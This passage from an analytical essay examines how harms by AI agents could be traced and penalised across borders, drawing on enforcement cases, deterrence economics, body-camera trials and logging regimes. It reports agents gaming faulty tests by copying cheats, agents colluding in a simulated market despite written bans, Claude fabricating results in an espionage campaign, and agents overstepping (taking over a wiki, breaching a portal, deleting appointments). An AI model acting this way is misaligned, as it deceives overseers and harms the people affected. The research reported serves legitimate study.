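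On October 20 Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, told a parliamentary committee that if foreign courts blocked it, Ofcom would at some point have to accept that it couldn't collect the fines. Tsai (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case*, relays a report from the political site Guido Fawkes that she said companies had paid 2 of 11 fines. Four of the sites had blocked British visitors, and three were running unchanged. In March Ofcom had counted 16 fines on six companies, worth nearly £4 million, so the two totals must have been counted differently.

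Counting only payments makes Ofcom look less effective than it is. A site that blocks British users has paid nothing, but it no longer exposes most British children to its content. Byrne says Ofcom sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four refused, all of them his clients. Most of the rest seem to have wanted to avoid a dispute, though this doesn't show that they fully complied.

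4chan is protected by both its free speech objection and the rule against enforcing foreign penalties, but many operators of AI agents would have only the second protection. An operator whose agent empties a bank account in London can't plausibly call that free speech, but the rule applies to a fine for almost anything. Congress is also considering two bills, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act, that would let Americans sue foreign agencies over orders that amount to censorship. If either bill passes, foreign regulators might hesitate to fine an American company over what its agents publish.

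### Operators linked to foreign states

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, November 2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in mid-September and attributed, with high confidence, to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Anthropic's model, Claude, to try to break into about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It succeeded in a few cases.

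From its detailed records of Claude's activity, Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people made perhaps four to six important decisions in each operation. The records also showed that Claude sometimes exaggerated its results or made them up.

Over about ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the campaign, banned the accounts, warned affected organizations and gave information to the authorities. The warnings were valuable because victims could repair their systems even if nobody caught the attackers. But the report named no individuals and announced no arrests. A ban also does little to hinder a state-backed group if it can open new accounts or switch to an open-weight model.

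The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) covers OpenAI's announcement on October 8, 2026 that it had banned accounts behind the two countries' influence campaigns. According to OpenAI, the Russian operators ran a front research center in Latin America, whose local staff apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian operators used seven fake journalist identities, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under those names.

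These campaigns are weaker evidence about agents than the espionage case because they used ChatGPT mostly as a writing tool. In both kinds of case, the model company could act against accounts but not against the people behind them. OpenAI's publicity may have hurt the Russian operators more than the ban did, because an account is easier to replace than a research center that people took seriously.

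Suing the state behind an operation is difficult even with good evidence. An American citizen in Maryland sued Ethiopia over spyware that had recorded his private communications. Researchers had traced the spyware to Ethiopia, but in 2017 a federal appeals court held that Ethiopia was immune because part of the wrongdoing had taken place abroad. An AI agent that a foreign intelligence service runs from its own country could raise the same problem.

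### The Bybit theft

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. The theft is a useful test of traceability because the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger, recorded every transfer of the stolen coins on that network, so anyone could follow them from one address to the next. Five days after the theft, the FBI announced that North Korea was responsible, published a list of the thieves' addresses and asked exchanges to block transactions with them.

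Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, published regular updates on the money.

| Update in 2025 | Still traceable | Lost track of | Frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 | 77% | 20% | 3% |
| March 20 | 88.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| April 21 | 68.6% | 27.6% | 3.8% |

Zhou put the total at $1.4 billion, slightly below the FBI's figure. By that count, investigators in April could still trace about $960 million, had lost track of $386 million, and had frozen only $54 million. The traceable share moved up and down by 20 percentage points, while the frozen share barely changed. Better tracing helped only when the money reached someone able and willing to stop it.

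In the largest early recovery, the team behind one of the stolen tokens took back 15,000 of them, worth about $43 million, within about a day. The token's built-in delay on withdrawals gave the team time to act. The $43 million may overlap with the frozen share in Zhou's figures. Bybit's customers didn't lose their money, because the exchange quickly replaced the stolen coins through loans and purchases.

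Most of the stolen ether went through THORChain, a cryptocurrency-swapping network that no company runs. Some went through eXch, an exchange that refused Bybit's early requests for help. German police shut down eXch at the end of April 2025 and seized about €34 million in cryptocurrency, but by then the Bybit money had left the exchange.

An earlier theft suggests how much the culprit's location matters. In 2016 a hacker stole about 120,000 bitcoin from another exchange, Bitfinex. The bitcoin ledger was just as public, but for years the authorities couldn't recover the money. In February 2022, American agents searched an online storage account belonging to Ilya Lichtenstein, who lived in New York, and found the keys to about 94,000 of the coins. They seized the coins and arrested him, and he later admitted the theft. Nobody can search a North Korean intelligence officer's files that way.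 Two cases can't prove a rule, but the stolen coins were similarly traceable in both, and the authorities recovered more than three-quarters of them after the Bitfinex theft and very little after the North Korean one.

### Orders to intermediaries

When the responsible person is out of reach, a court can order an intermediary that person depends on to act, if the intermediary is within its jurisdiction and the court has the power to give it orders. In Britain, Ofcom can ask a court to make payment companies and advertisers stop serving a website, or to make internet providers block it. Byrne says 4chan already expects to be blocked, and notes that British users could get around the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country.

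App stores are harder to avoid, because most people get their apps from Apple or Google. An EU ban on AI apps that create fake nude pictures of people took effect on December 2, 2026, with fines of up to €35 million. The developers of such apps can be anywhere. According to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026), the European Commission was already asking Google, Apple and Meta how the apps reach users through their platforms.

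Brazil has used intermediaries to exclude a large company from its market. In August 2024 its Supreme Court blocked the social network X, which had refused to remove certain accounts and no longer had a legal representative in the country. The court also froze the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, a satellite internet company with the same principal owner, Elon Musk, and threatened to fine people who used VPNs to reach X. The court let X return about five weeks later, after it had paid 28.6 million reais in fines and appointed a representative.

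This worked because X wanted its Brazilian users back. The method was also crude. It affected Starlink, a separate company, and millions of people lost access to X because its owner was in a dispute with a judge. In September, X briefly became available again to some Brazilians after it changed the network that delivered its pages. X said this was accidental.

Excluding a company from a market is less effective when people can run its AI software themselves. In January 2025 the Italian data protection authority ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the company's app disappeared from Italian app stores. But anyone in Italy could still download DeepSeek's open-weight models and run an agent on them. Exclusion also has little effect on an operator who isn't selling anything. An order against a harmful agent's operator would therefore work best if it cut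 off services the agent needs, such as a rented server or a payment account, but the operator could avoid it by moving to a country whose companies don't have to obey it.

### Asset freezes and sanctions

To freeze an asset, a court or government needs power over the asset itself or over someone who controls it, usually a bank. Some cryptocurrencies also have an issuer that can freeze them. Tether, which issues the most widely used digital dollar, can stop anyone from moving particular tokens. Bitcoin and ether have no issuer, so a thief who quickly swaps tokens for them can avoid this kind of freeze.

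Freezing a foreign state's assets may recover little of what it owes. In 2018 an American court ordered North Korea to pay $501 million to the family of Otto Warmbier, an American student who died in 2017 shortly after North Korea released him from prison. The family could sue because Congress has lifted immunity for certain claims against states that the US government lists as sponsors of terrorism. They later received about $240,000 and $2.2 million from North Korean funds frozen in the United States, together less than half a percent of the judgment. They also had a claim to the proceeds of a seized North Korean ship.

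Sanctions are broader than freezes because they also forbid others from doing business with the target. A government can impose them without first winning a trial, which makes them fast but gives the target less chance to dispute the evidence. They work best against someone who needs dollars or foreign banks.

On December 31, 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, a Moscow organization that it said had used generative AI to produce disinformation about the American election. According to the Treasury, Russian military intelligence had helped pay for the center's own server for AI tools. The center wanted the server so that foreign web hosts couldn't shut it down, which means it was already avoiding the usual intermediaries before it was sanctioned.

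The Russian cryptocurrency exchange Garantex kept operating for almost three years after the United States sanctioned it in April 2022. American, German and Finnish authorities seized its websites and servers in March 2025, and Tether froze about $28 million. In August 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a new exchange, Grinex, saying that Garantex's staff had set it up to continue the business.

Sanctions also require a person or organization to target. In 2022 the Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, after North Korean hackers used it. Parts of the program run automatically on the Ethereum network, and nobody can change or stop them. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that these parts were not anyone's property, so the law didn't let the Treasury block them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. An AI agent that keeps running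 after its operator has lost control could raise a similar question, although it would usually need a server that somebody owns.

### Indictments that restrict travel

Prosecutors can charge someone they have no power to arrest and wait for that person to travel. They need a named individual, evidence they are willing to make public, and a country that will hand the person over. The Russian businessman Vladislav Klyushin traded on company results that his associates stole by hacking. Swiss police arrested him at the request of the United States when he flew to Switzerland for a skiing holiday in March 2021. An American court sentenced him to nine years in prison, but he went home in a prisoner exchange in August 2024.

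State-linked hackers can also be arrested when they travel. Italian police arrested Xu Zewei in Milan in July 2025 because American prosecutors accused him of hacking for Chinese state security. But none of the five Chinese military officers whom the United States charged with hacking in 2014 has stood trial. China and Russia don't extradite their own citizens, so an accused person can avoid arrest by staying home or by visiting only countries that won't hand them over.

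noyb hopes to put Clearview's managers under similar pressure. It filed a criminal complaint against them in Austria in October 2025, because Austrian law makes some data protection violations a crime. If prosecutors take up the case, the managers could face arrest when they visit Europe. The Dutch regulator has also looked into whether the company's directors are personally liable.

In cases against people who misuse AI agents, the difficult requirement is often identifying the individual. Anthropic's records were good enough to attribute the 2025 campaign to a state-sponsored group, but prosecutors would have to show who was operating the agents. A de facto travel ban is a much lighter penalty than prison, though it can matter to a young programmer who hopes to work abroad.

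### Recognition of judgments

A person who wins compensation in one country can ask a court in another to recognize and enforce the judgment. State law generally governs this in the United States. California and New York recognize foreign judgments for money but exclude fines and other penalties, so a person harmed by an American company may be able to collect when a European regulator can't. In 2013, the Ninth Circuit let a woman enforce a Japanese judgment of about $1.2 million against a church in California.

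If Helmut Leitner, whose Austrian wiki OpenAI's agents took over, won compensation in an Austrian court, he could ask a California court to enforce the judgment. The Austrian court must have had jurisdiction, and OpenAI must have received notice and a fair hearing. OpenAI has plenty of assets in California, so a modest award would be worth pursuing if it exceeded the legal costs.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention is meant to make recognition of foreign judgments more predictable. A court in one member country must recognize a qualifying judgment from another without reconsidering who should have won. It can refuse for specified reasons, such as fraud, lack of notice, or a clear conflict with its country's public policy. The convention took effect in September 2023 between Ukraine and the EU (except Denmark), and in July 2025 for the UK. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified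 it.

The convention covers civil and commercial cases, so it wouldn't help a regulator collect a fine. It excludes defamation and privacy claims, two likely complaints about AI agents. Because both countries must already be members when a lawsuit begins, few judgments can have been enforced under it so far.

Its limits would also affect the dental clinic in Vienna whose appointments an agent deleted. A judgment qualifies only if the case has one of several links with the country where the court sits. For a claim that doesn't involve a contract, the main link is that an act in that country caused death, physical injury, or damage to tangible property. Deleted appointments are not tangible property, and the operator typed his instruction in Brazil. The clinic could rely on other links if the operator had agreed to the Austrian court's jurisdiction or had argued the case there without objecting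 to it, but he could avoid both by refusing to agree and taking no part in the case.

Brazil was not a member when the convention took effect for Britain, so the clinic would in any case have to rely on Brazilian law. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice recognizes foreign judgments if they meet its conditions, including proper notice to the defendant. To recover the cost of a week of missed appointments, the clinic would first have to deliver the court papers to a man in Brazil, win in Austria and pay for lawyers in both countries.

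## Whether being recorded deters

A log could do some good even if nobody reads it. People who know their agents leave a record may take more care, because they expect to be held responsible for any harm. How much more care they take depends on what they think will happen after the recording.

### The expected cost of causing harm

The standard economic account of deterrence comes from Gary Becker, in *Crime and Punishment* (1974), a reprint of an article he published in 1968. Becker assumes that a person commits an offense if they expect to get more out of it than out of spending the same time and money on something else. He writes the expected value of the offense as

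EU = p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y)

Here Y is the gain from the offense, including any satisfaction, f is the punishment converted into money, and p is the chance of conviction. U is the value the person puts on each outcome. For someone indifferent to risk, the formula reduces to Y − pf. The law therefore deters that person when the gain is less than P × S, where S is the sanction and P is the chance of suffering it. The sanction can be anything the person would pay to avoid, such as a fine, a prison term or the loss of customers.

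For harm by an AI agent, P is the chance that all six steps from an act to a consequence succeed. As before, it is calculated by multiplying the chances of the steps. The figures in this table are invented, and both deployers face a sanction of $100,000.

| Chance that | Ordinary deployer | Anonymous foreign deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Software records the act | 0.5 | 1 |
| Someone reads the record | 0.5 | 0.5 |
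| Someone traces the act to the deployer | 0.4 | 0.02 |
| The deployer is liable | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| A forum has jurisdiction | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Someone enforces the decision | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| All six steps succeed (P) | 0.015 | 0.00006 |
| Expected sanction (P × S) | $1,500 | $6 |

Perfect recording would only double the ordinary deployer's expected sanction, to $3,000. The foreign deployer's software already records everything, and the expected sanction is still $6. Doubling any one of the six chances doubles the expected sanction, but no chance can exceed 1, so the smallest ones have the most room to rise. Perfect tracing would multiply the foreign deployer's expected sanction by 50, but only to $300, because the last two chances are so low.

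This calculation slightly understates the effect of logs, because a better log can also raise the chances at the later steps. Suppose perfect recording includes the deployer's account details and sends an alert when something goes wrong. If the chance that someone reads the record then rises from 0.5 to 0.7, and the chance of tracing the act from 0.4 to 0.6, the ordinary deployer's expected sanction becomes $6,300. Logs may also work well inside a company, where an employer that reads its agents' logs knows which employee gave the instructions and can discipline that person without going to court.

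People can also respond to records by avoiding them. Becker noted that cash suits illegal deals better than checks because it leaves no record. He thought growing illegal activity could explain why currency in circulation in the United States rose from 5 percent of consumer spending in 1929 to 8 percent in 1965. The inference is loose, since people hold cash for many reasons. An operator who worries about a model provider's logs can similarly avoid them by running an open-weight model at home.

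### Certainty, speed and severity

If deterrence depended only on P × S, a government could save money by catching fewer people and punishing them more. A 10 percent chance of losing $10,000 and a 1 percent chance of losing $100,000 have the same expected cost, but the second needs fewer investigators. Becker shows that this would be the cheapest policy if offenders were indifferent to risk.

When the chance of being sanctioned is very small, the sanction needed to deter becomes absurdly large. Deterring the ordinary deployer from an act worth $5,000 would take a sanction of more than $333,000, and deterring the anonymous foreign deployer from the same act would take more than $83 million. Becker also suggests that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very harsh, so raising the sanction S can lower the probability P.

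Research on crime suggests another reason not to rely on severity. In *Deterrence*, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concludes that the certainty of being caught deters crime more effectively than the severity of punishment. NIJ, the US Justice Department's research agency, summarizes an earlier essay of his in *Five Things About Deterrence*, which calls the chance of being caught "vastly more effective" than even draconian punishment. A review from the research company NSI (2024) ranks likelihood first, speed second and severity last. In Becker's model, people who like taking risks respond more to the chance of punishment than to its severity.

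These findings partly support logging, because recording, reading and tracing help to catch people. If certainty matters more than severity, a regulator with a fixed budget may achieve more by reading more logs than by seeking larger fines. But for most ordinary crimes, catching someone means taking them into custody. A person who runs an agent from a country that won't extradite its citizens has much less to fear than an arrested burglar, even if investigators know exactly who that person is. Punishment can also be slow, as Clearview AI's four-year fight over a British fine shows.

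Whether a log deters people depends on their own estimate of the risk, which may be wrong. A log cannot deter a deployer who doesn't know about it. If deployers assume that somebody reads the logs, the logs may deter them for a while even if nobody does.

### Deployers who cannot pay

The deterrent effect of the $100,000 sanction also depends on the deployer having $100,000. Steven Shavell's *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) analyzes how people behave when they can't pay in full for the harm they cause. Someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a $100,000 liability as if it were $30,000, since they can't lose more than they have. They may therefore take too little care, or start a risky activity they would avoid if they had to pay for all the harm.

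Suppose an agent has a 2 percent chance each year of causing a $100,000 loss, and a $500 check by the deployer would halve that chance. The check is worthwhile overall because it prevents an expected loss of $1,000. Whether the deployer pays for it depends on their assets and on whether liability is strict or requires negligence. In this example, the check counts as reasonable care, so a deployer who pays for it isn't negligent.

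| Deployer's assets | Expected cost without the check | With the check, strict liability | With the check, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 | $500 |
| $30,000 | $600 | $800 | $500 |
| $20,000 | $400 | $700 | $500 |

The deployer with $100,000 buys the check under either rule. The deployer with $30,000 buys it only under the negligence rule, and the one with $20,000 never buys it. Shavell likewise finds that the problem is generally less serious under negligence, because a careful person escapes liability entirely, whereas under strict liability, taking care only makes an accident less likely.

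The table also assumes that victims always collect whatever the deployer has. If they collect only 1.5 percent of the time, as in the earlier example, even the deployer with $100,000 expects to pay $30 a year without the check, so it has no financial reason to buy the check.

In *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan propose separating "judgment-proof" defendants, who can't pay, from "disappearing" defendants, who can't be found. They point out that earlier writers had used the terms as synonyms. A larger fine may deter a rich company that expects to escape most of the time, but it won't further deter a deployer who would already lose everything they own. Better tracing helps in both cases, but with a poor deployer it can only make the victim more likely to get a small sum.

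Shavell considers several remedies. The law can require liability insurance or a minimum level of assets, or make another party liable if that party has money and can control the injurer. It can also regulate safety directly or threaten prison, which deters even people with no money but is expensive for society.

Insurance is the remedy that logs could help most. People with few assets have little reason to buy it voluntarily. If someone with $30,000 buys $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium pays for losses they would never have had to bear. Shavell finds that compulsory insurance leads people to take the right amount of care if the insurer can observe their precautions and adjust the premium. If the insurer can't, full cover removes their reason to be careful. An insurer could use an agent's logs to check whether a person really approves large payments, and charge less if so. The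 deployer would then have a reason to take care before anything went wrong.

Shavell (2005) notes in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that such requirements may also keep people with few assets out of an activity. Some of those people should be allowed to take part. For example, a student whose agent has a tiny chance of causing a $1 million loss might be able to pay for the expected harm but could not show a regulator $1 million.

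### Police body cameras

Police body cameras offer a good test of whether recording changes behavior. Police departments know which officer wore each camera, employ that officer, and can discipline them. Tracing and jurisdiction, which are hard with anonymous agents, are therefore fairly easy.

The largest randomized trial of police body cameras took place in Washington, DC. Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock report in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras* that the city's police department randomly assigned cameras to 1,189 officers and left 1,035 without them. The researchers followed both groups for at least seven months. Officers with cameras uploaded an average of about 665 videos a year, compared with 14 for the others.

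The trial found no statistically significant effect of cameras on officers' uses of force or on complaints from the public. The best estimate was that cameras increased uses of force by 74 per 1,000 officers a year, with a standard error of 87, and complaints by 57, with a standard error of 41. The 95 percent confidence interval for uses of force runs from about 97 fewer to 245 more, so the trial doesn't show that cameras made officers more violent.

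Yokum and colleagues considered what might have hidden a real effect. Officers without cameras often worked alongside officers who had them, and might have changed their behavior as well. But neither group's record changed noticeably when the cameras arrived. Phones and security cameras might also have been recording the officers already, so one more camera made no difference. But the researchers found no effect at night either, when there are fewer other cameras. Washington may still be unusual, although the results were similar in all seven of its police districts.

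Other trials have been more encouraging about complaints. *Body‐worn cameras’ effects on police officers and citizen behavior* (Lum, Koper and colleagues, 2020) combined 30 studies, mostly American. On average, cameras reduced complaints by 16.6 percent (confidence interval 0.7 to 30.0 percent). The estimated reduction in the use of force was 6.8 percent, but the interval ran from a 19.5 percent fall to a 7.9 percent rise.

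The fall in complaints could mean that officers behaved better, that people made fewer false complaints, or that people thought a recording would make it pointless to complain. Lum and colleagues could not tell which. They found signs that cameras reduce the use of force more in departments that give officers little choice about when to record, but they say this needs further testing. The evidence did not support the worry that officers would avoid doing their jobs on camera, since cameras had no clear effect on arrests or on the activities that officers started themselves.

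Comparisons before and after the introduction of cameras can suggest a much larger effect than randomized comparisons do. In one experiment covering seven sites and 1,847 officers, complaints fell by 93 percent after the cameras arrived but did not differ significantly between shifts with and without cameras. The cameras may have influenced officers even on shifts when they didn't wear them, but the experiment can't rule out that another change at the same time caused the fall.

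A later review is less favorable on complaints, but it covers police reforms in general. *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings* (Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues, 2025) combined 18 American studies, 10 about body cameras and the rest about measures such as training. The estimated reductions were 11 percent for use of force and 18 percent for complaints, neither statistically significant. The only clear reduction, of about 31 percent, came from two studies in which participation was voluntary. Officers who volunteer may already want to improve, so a compulsory program might achieve less.

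These studies measure the effect of wearing a camera, and mostly don't report how often supervisors watched the videos or disciplined anyone. Much of the force police use is also lawful, so even a camera that deterred all misconduct wouldn't eliminate it. The evidence still counts against the idea that recording alone greatly changes behavior, even when the people recorded and their employer are known.

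### Cybercrime and bank reports

Computers record many intrusions in detail, but the police arrest few of the intruders. In *To Catch a Hacker* (2018), the American think tank Third Way estimated that about 3 in every 1,000 cybercrimes reported to the FBI's complaint center led to an arrest, and that the true rate, including unreported crimes, might be closer to 1 in 2,000. At the time, American police were solving about 18 percent of reported property crimes and 46 percent of violent ones. The estimate is rough and old. The FBI's more recent annual reports give the number of complaints, about 860,000 in 2024, but not the share that led to an arrest.

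With a 0.3 percent chance of arrest and a sanction worth $100,000, a cybercriminal's expected sanction is $300 per crime. But someone who commits 200 crimes, each with an independent 0.3 percent chance of arrest, has about a 45 percent chance of being arrested at least once. The low arrest rate also doesn't show how many people would commit cybercrime if computers kept no logs.

Bank reports of suspicious transactions come closer to a full accountability system than most agent logs do. Banks must check their customers' identities and send these reports to a government office, so each report usually names someone and has an official reader. American institutions filed about 4.6 million of them in fiscal year 2023.

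Authorities follow up on only a small share of these reports. Europol, the EU's police agency, found in 2017 that member states investigated about 10 percent of them further. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, law enforcement followed up with the typical bank on about 4 percent of its reports. The institute represents large banks, which want lighter reporting rules, and its figure doesn't count cases where investigators search the reports without contacting the bank.

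Investigators who already have a suspect find the reports more useful. The criminal investigation division of the US tax agency has said that in more than 80 percent of the cases it recommended for prosecution in fiscal years 2021 to 2023, the main suspect had a related bank filing. Those filings include routine reports of large cash transactions as well as reports of suspicious ones. Officials therefore often find a filing on the people they pursue, but the figure doesn't show how many of the millions of other filings anyone reads.

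It is uncertain whether being recorded deters misconduct. Some criminals split up their deposits to stay below the amount that triggers a cash report, so they care about being reported but change their method instead of stopping. Agent logs could have the same effect. If a rule required detailed logs only for payments above $10,000, an operator could instruct an agent to make many smaller payments.

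### Rejected work and copied cheating

Deterrence works differently on AI agents than on the people who run them, because an agent has no money or freedom of its own to lose. But an agent's actions depend on its training and on the text it receives, which can include records of what other agents did. A record can therefore change an agent's behavior without deterring the person who runs it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents had to solve programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code would fail. They could pass it only by cheating, for example by writing code that recognized the test and returned the expected answer. The agents were told not to do this, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Only 7 percent of agents working alone cheated.

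In most experiments, the agents worked in teams and could read a file containing their teammates' earlier code. The software normally labeled each submission "accepted" or "rejected". This table combines results from several experiments with the same model, GPT-5.6 Luna, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the file contained | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
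| A cheat labeled "accepted" | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalized the cheater | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had assessed | 34% |

The AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the file still cheated. Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. An agent that sees a cheat labeled "accepted" learns that the system allows it. An agent can also learn from the code how to pass a test that honest work can't pass, even if the reviewer rejected the cheat.

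The file therefore served as both evidence for an auditor and instructions for the next agent. One possible solution is to keep the full log for auditors but remove rejected cheats from the copy agents can read. Vaid suggests testing whether this would stop the cheats from spreading.

Warnings worked better if they arrived early. A warning from an honest agent in the team's chat reduced cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 when the file didn't label the cheat. But 82 percent of agents cheated despite a warning when the file labeled the cheat "accepted".

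Results also varied greatly by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. Differences in training may explain this, although Vaid notes that another team found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The experiments covered only programming problems, and the researcher planted the first cheat in most of them.

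None of these agents lost anything by cheating. The penalty in the audit note was only a line of text about another agent. The experiments show that telling agents about rejection and punishment is a weak safeguard, but they don't test how an agent behaves when the system enforces penalties against it.

### Enforced penalties in a simulated market

In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared written rules with enforced penalties. They put two AI agents in charge of rival firms that sold the same two products. In each round, the agents chose how much of each product to make, and the combined output of a product determined its price. The agents could raise their profits by dividing the market, so that each firm specialized in one product and faced little competition. They couldn't send each other messages, but they could see each other's past sales.

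The researchers ran the market under three conditions, 90 times each. In the first, the agents had no rules about collusion. In the second, their instructions banned it. In the third, a program monitored the public sales figures and imposed penalties automatically, starting with a warning. Later penalties were fines of 35, 75 or 100 percent of a firm's profit for the round, and a firm that persisted could be suspended from the market. A firm could also regain good standing.

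| Conditions | Runs with severe collusion |
|---|---|
| No rules | 50.0% |
| Written ban | 44.4% |
| Enforced penalties | 5.6% |

The written ban made little difference overall, and average collusion rose with one model, GPT-5 Mini. Enforced penalties reduced average collusion in all six combinations of models.

The researchers designed the penalties with Becker's condition in mind. An agent has no reason to collude if the chance of a penalty times its size is at least as large as the extra profit. Suppose collusion raises a firm's profit for one round from $1,000 to $1,200. A fine of 35 percent of the $1,200 would cost it $420, so colluding stops paying once the chance of a fine exceeds about 48 percent. A program that checks every round can reach that level far more easily than a regulator that reads a few logs a year.

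The program issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, with at least one penalty in 81 of the 90 runs. The first penalty came, on average, at about the fifth round. Seeing the rules was therefore not enough to make the agents follow them. Much of the improvement may have come from repeated correction, which still helps but requires continued monitoring.

The design also leaves some doubt about what caused the improvement. The agents under enforcement received a notice each round about their status, possible penalties and how to recover, and these notices may have helped even without the fines. The program also looked for specialization and concentration, which the researchers used to measure collusion, so an agent could have learned to keep those figures low while limiting competition in another way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents might learn to exploit fixed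 thresholds, and that a two-firm market leaves out much of real business.

The program in this market had data on every sale, including which firm had made it, and could take the firm's profits at once, so steps that are uncertain in the real world were close to certain. A company could build something similar for its own agents, for example by automatically withdrawing an agent's permission to spend money after an unauthorized purchase. A marketplace could do the same to the agents that trade on it. But a thief who runs an agent on a private machine has no reason to install such a program.

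## Matching logging rules with bodies that can act on them

In the simulated market, a single program read the records and imposed the penalties, but in practice one law often requires a record and a different body decides what happens next. A logging regime is a set of rules on what a record must contain, how long it must be kept and who may see it. Whether it leads to accountability depends on who may demand the log, who can bring a complaint, what the body hearing the complaint can order and whom it has authority over. Several older systems outside AI have good answers to most of these questions.

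### Flight recorders and accident investigators

An American airliner carries a flight data recorder, which stores about 90 measurements, such as altitude and the positions of the controls, for at least the last 25 hours of operation. A second recorder captures sound in the cockpit. After a crash, investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) take both recorders and can subpoena other evidence. They usually let the airline, the manufacturer and the unions help with the technical work, but keep out lawyers and insurers. The board then publishes the probable cause and recommends changes.

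Under the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the only purpose of such an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame or liability. American law supports this by keeping the board's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages and restricting the release of cockpit recordings. Victims can still sue, using their own experts and the factual evidence. Pilots and engineers therefore have less to lose by admitting a mistake to investigators, though they aren't immune from punishment.

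Under the convention, the country where a plane crashes normally leads the investigation, and the countries of the airline and the manufacturer can take part. If a foreign airliner crashes in Australia, Australian investigators can collect the recorders from the wreckage. By contrast, when OpenAI's agent broke into Australia's Medicare portal, the detailed record was in California.

Flight recorders can lose evidence too. In January 2024, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane over Oregon. The cockpit recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, and nobody switched it off in time after the landing, so it recorded over the sound of the emergency.

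The NTSB can't order anyone to follow its advice. After a midair collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025, the board made 33 recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation. *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that the board rejected 11 of the agency's responses. The FAA had not agreed, for example, to require equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft.

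The board still has influence because people trust its reports and because the FAA can ground planes when it agrees with them. No American agency licenses AI agents as the FAA licenses planes, so a similar board for AI would have to rely much more on publicity.

### Domain-name arbitration

If someone registers a website address that imitates a trademark, the trademark's owner can get the address canceled or transferred without going to court. ICANN, the organization that coordinates internet addresses, adopted this procedure in 1999. The procedure covers .com and many other endings, wherever the two sides live.

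1. The trademark owner files a complaint with an approved body, such as the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which charges $1,500 for a simple case.
2. The registrar, the company that manages the registration, locks the address and tells WIPO who registered it.
3. The registrant has 20 days to reply.
4. A panelist decides the case on written evidence, normally within 14 days. The owner has to show that the address is confusingly similar to the trademark, that the registrant has no legitimate interest in it, and that the registrant registered and used it in bad faith.
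5. If the owner wins, the registrar carries out the decision after 10 business days, unless the registrant has gone to court.

WIPO receives about 6,000 of these complaints a year. The system works across borders because ICANN's contracts require registrars to apply the policy, and registrars' contracts require customers to accept it. The registrar already controls the address, so nobody has to go to a foreign court. A registrant who gives a false name and ignores the complaint can still lose the address.

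Web hosts and model providers could put similar terms in their contracts with people who run agents. Scott Shambaugh could then have asked a panel to suspend MJ Rathbun's accounts without first finding out who ran the agent. But suspending an agent doesn't compensate the people it harmed, and domain-name panels can't award damages. An operator who runs an open-weight model at home also has no contract with a model provider, so a panel would have to rely on the platforms the agent uses.

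Cheap arbitration may favor the side that starts it. Trademark owners choose the arbitration body, which gives each body a reason to please them. Owners win more than 90 percent of the cases that WIPO panels decide, but this is weak evidence of bias because many registrants have no defense and don't reply. The law professor Michael Geist found in 2001 that owners won about 83 percent of cases with one panelist but 60 percent of those with three. This comparison probably exaggerates any bias, because registrants who defend themselves are more likely to ask for three panelists.

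Agent disputes would also be harder to decide. A panelist can compare an address with a trademark in a few minutes, but deciding whether an agent wrote an unfair article or exceeded its instructions when making a purchase takes more evidence and leaves more room for error.

### Card chargebacks

A customer who disputes a card payment complains to the bank that issued the card. If the claim looks valid, that bank takes the money back from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant. The merchant can respond with evidence, such as an order record or a delivery receipt. If the two banks still disagree, the card network decides. The customer pays nothing for this and doesn't need a lawyer.

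A card network's rules can be enforced against a merchant in another country because the merchant's bank has agreed to them and handles the money from its sales. A merchant with too many disputes pays extra fees and can lose the ability to accept cards. Few shops can afford that, so the banks can credibly threaten even a merchant that no court could easily reach.

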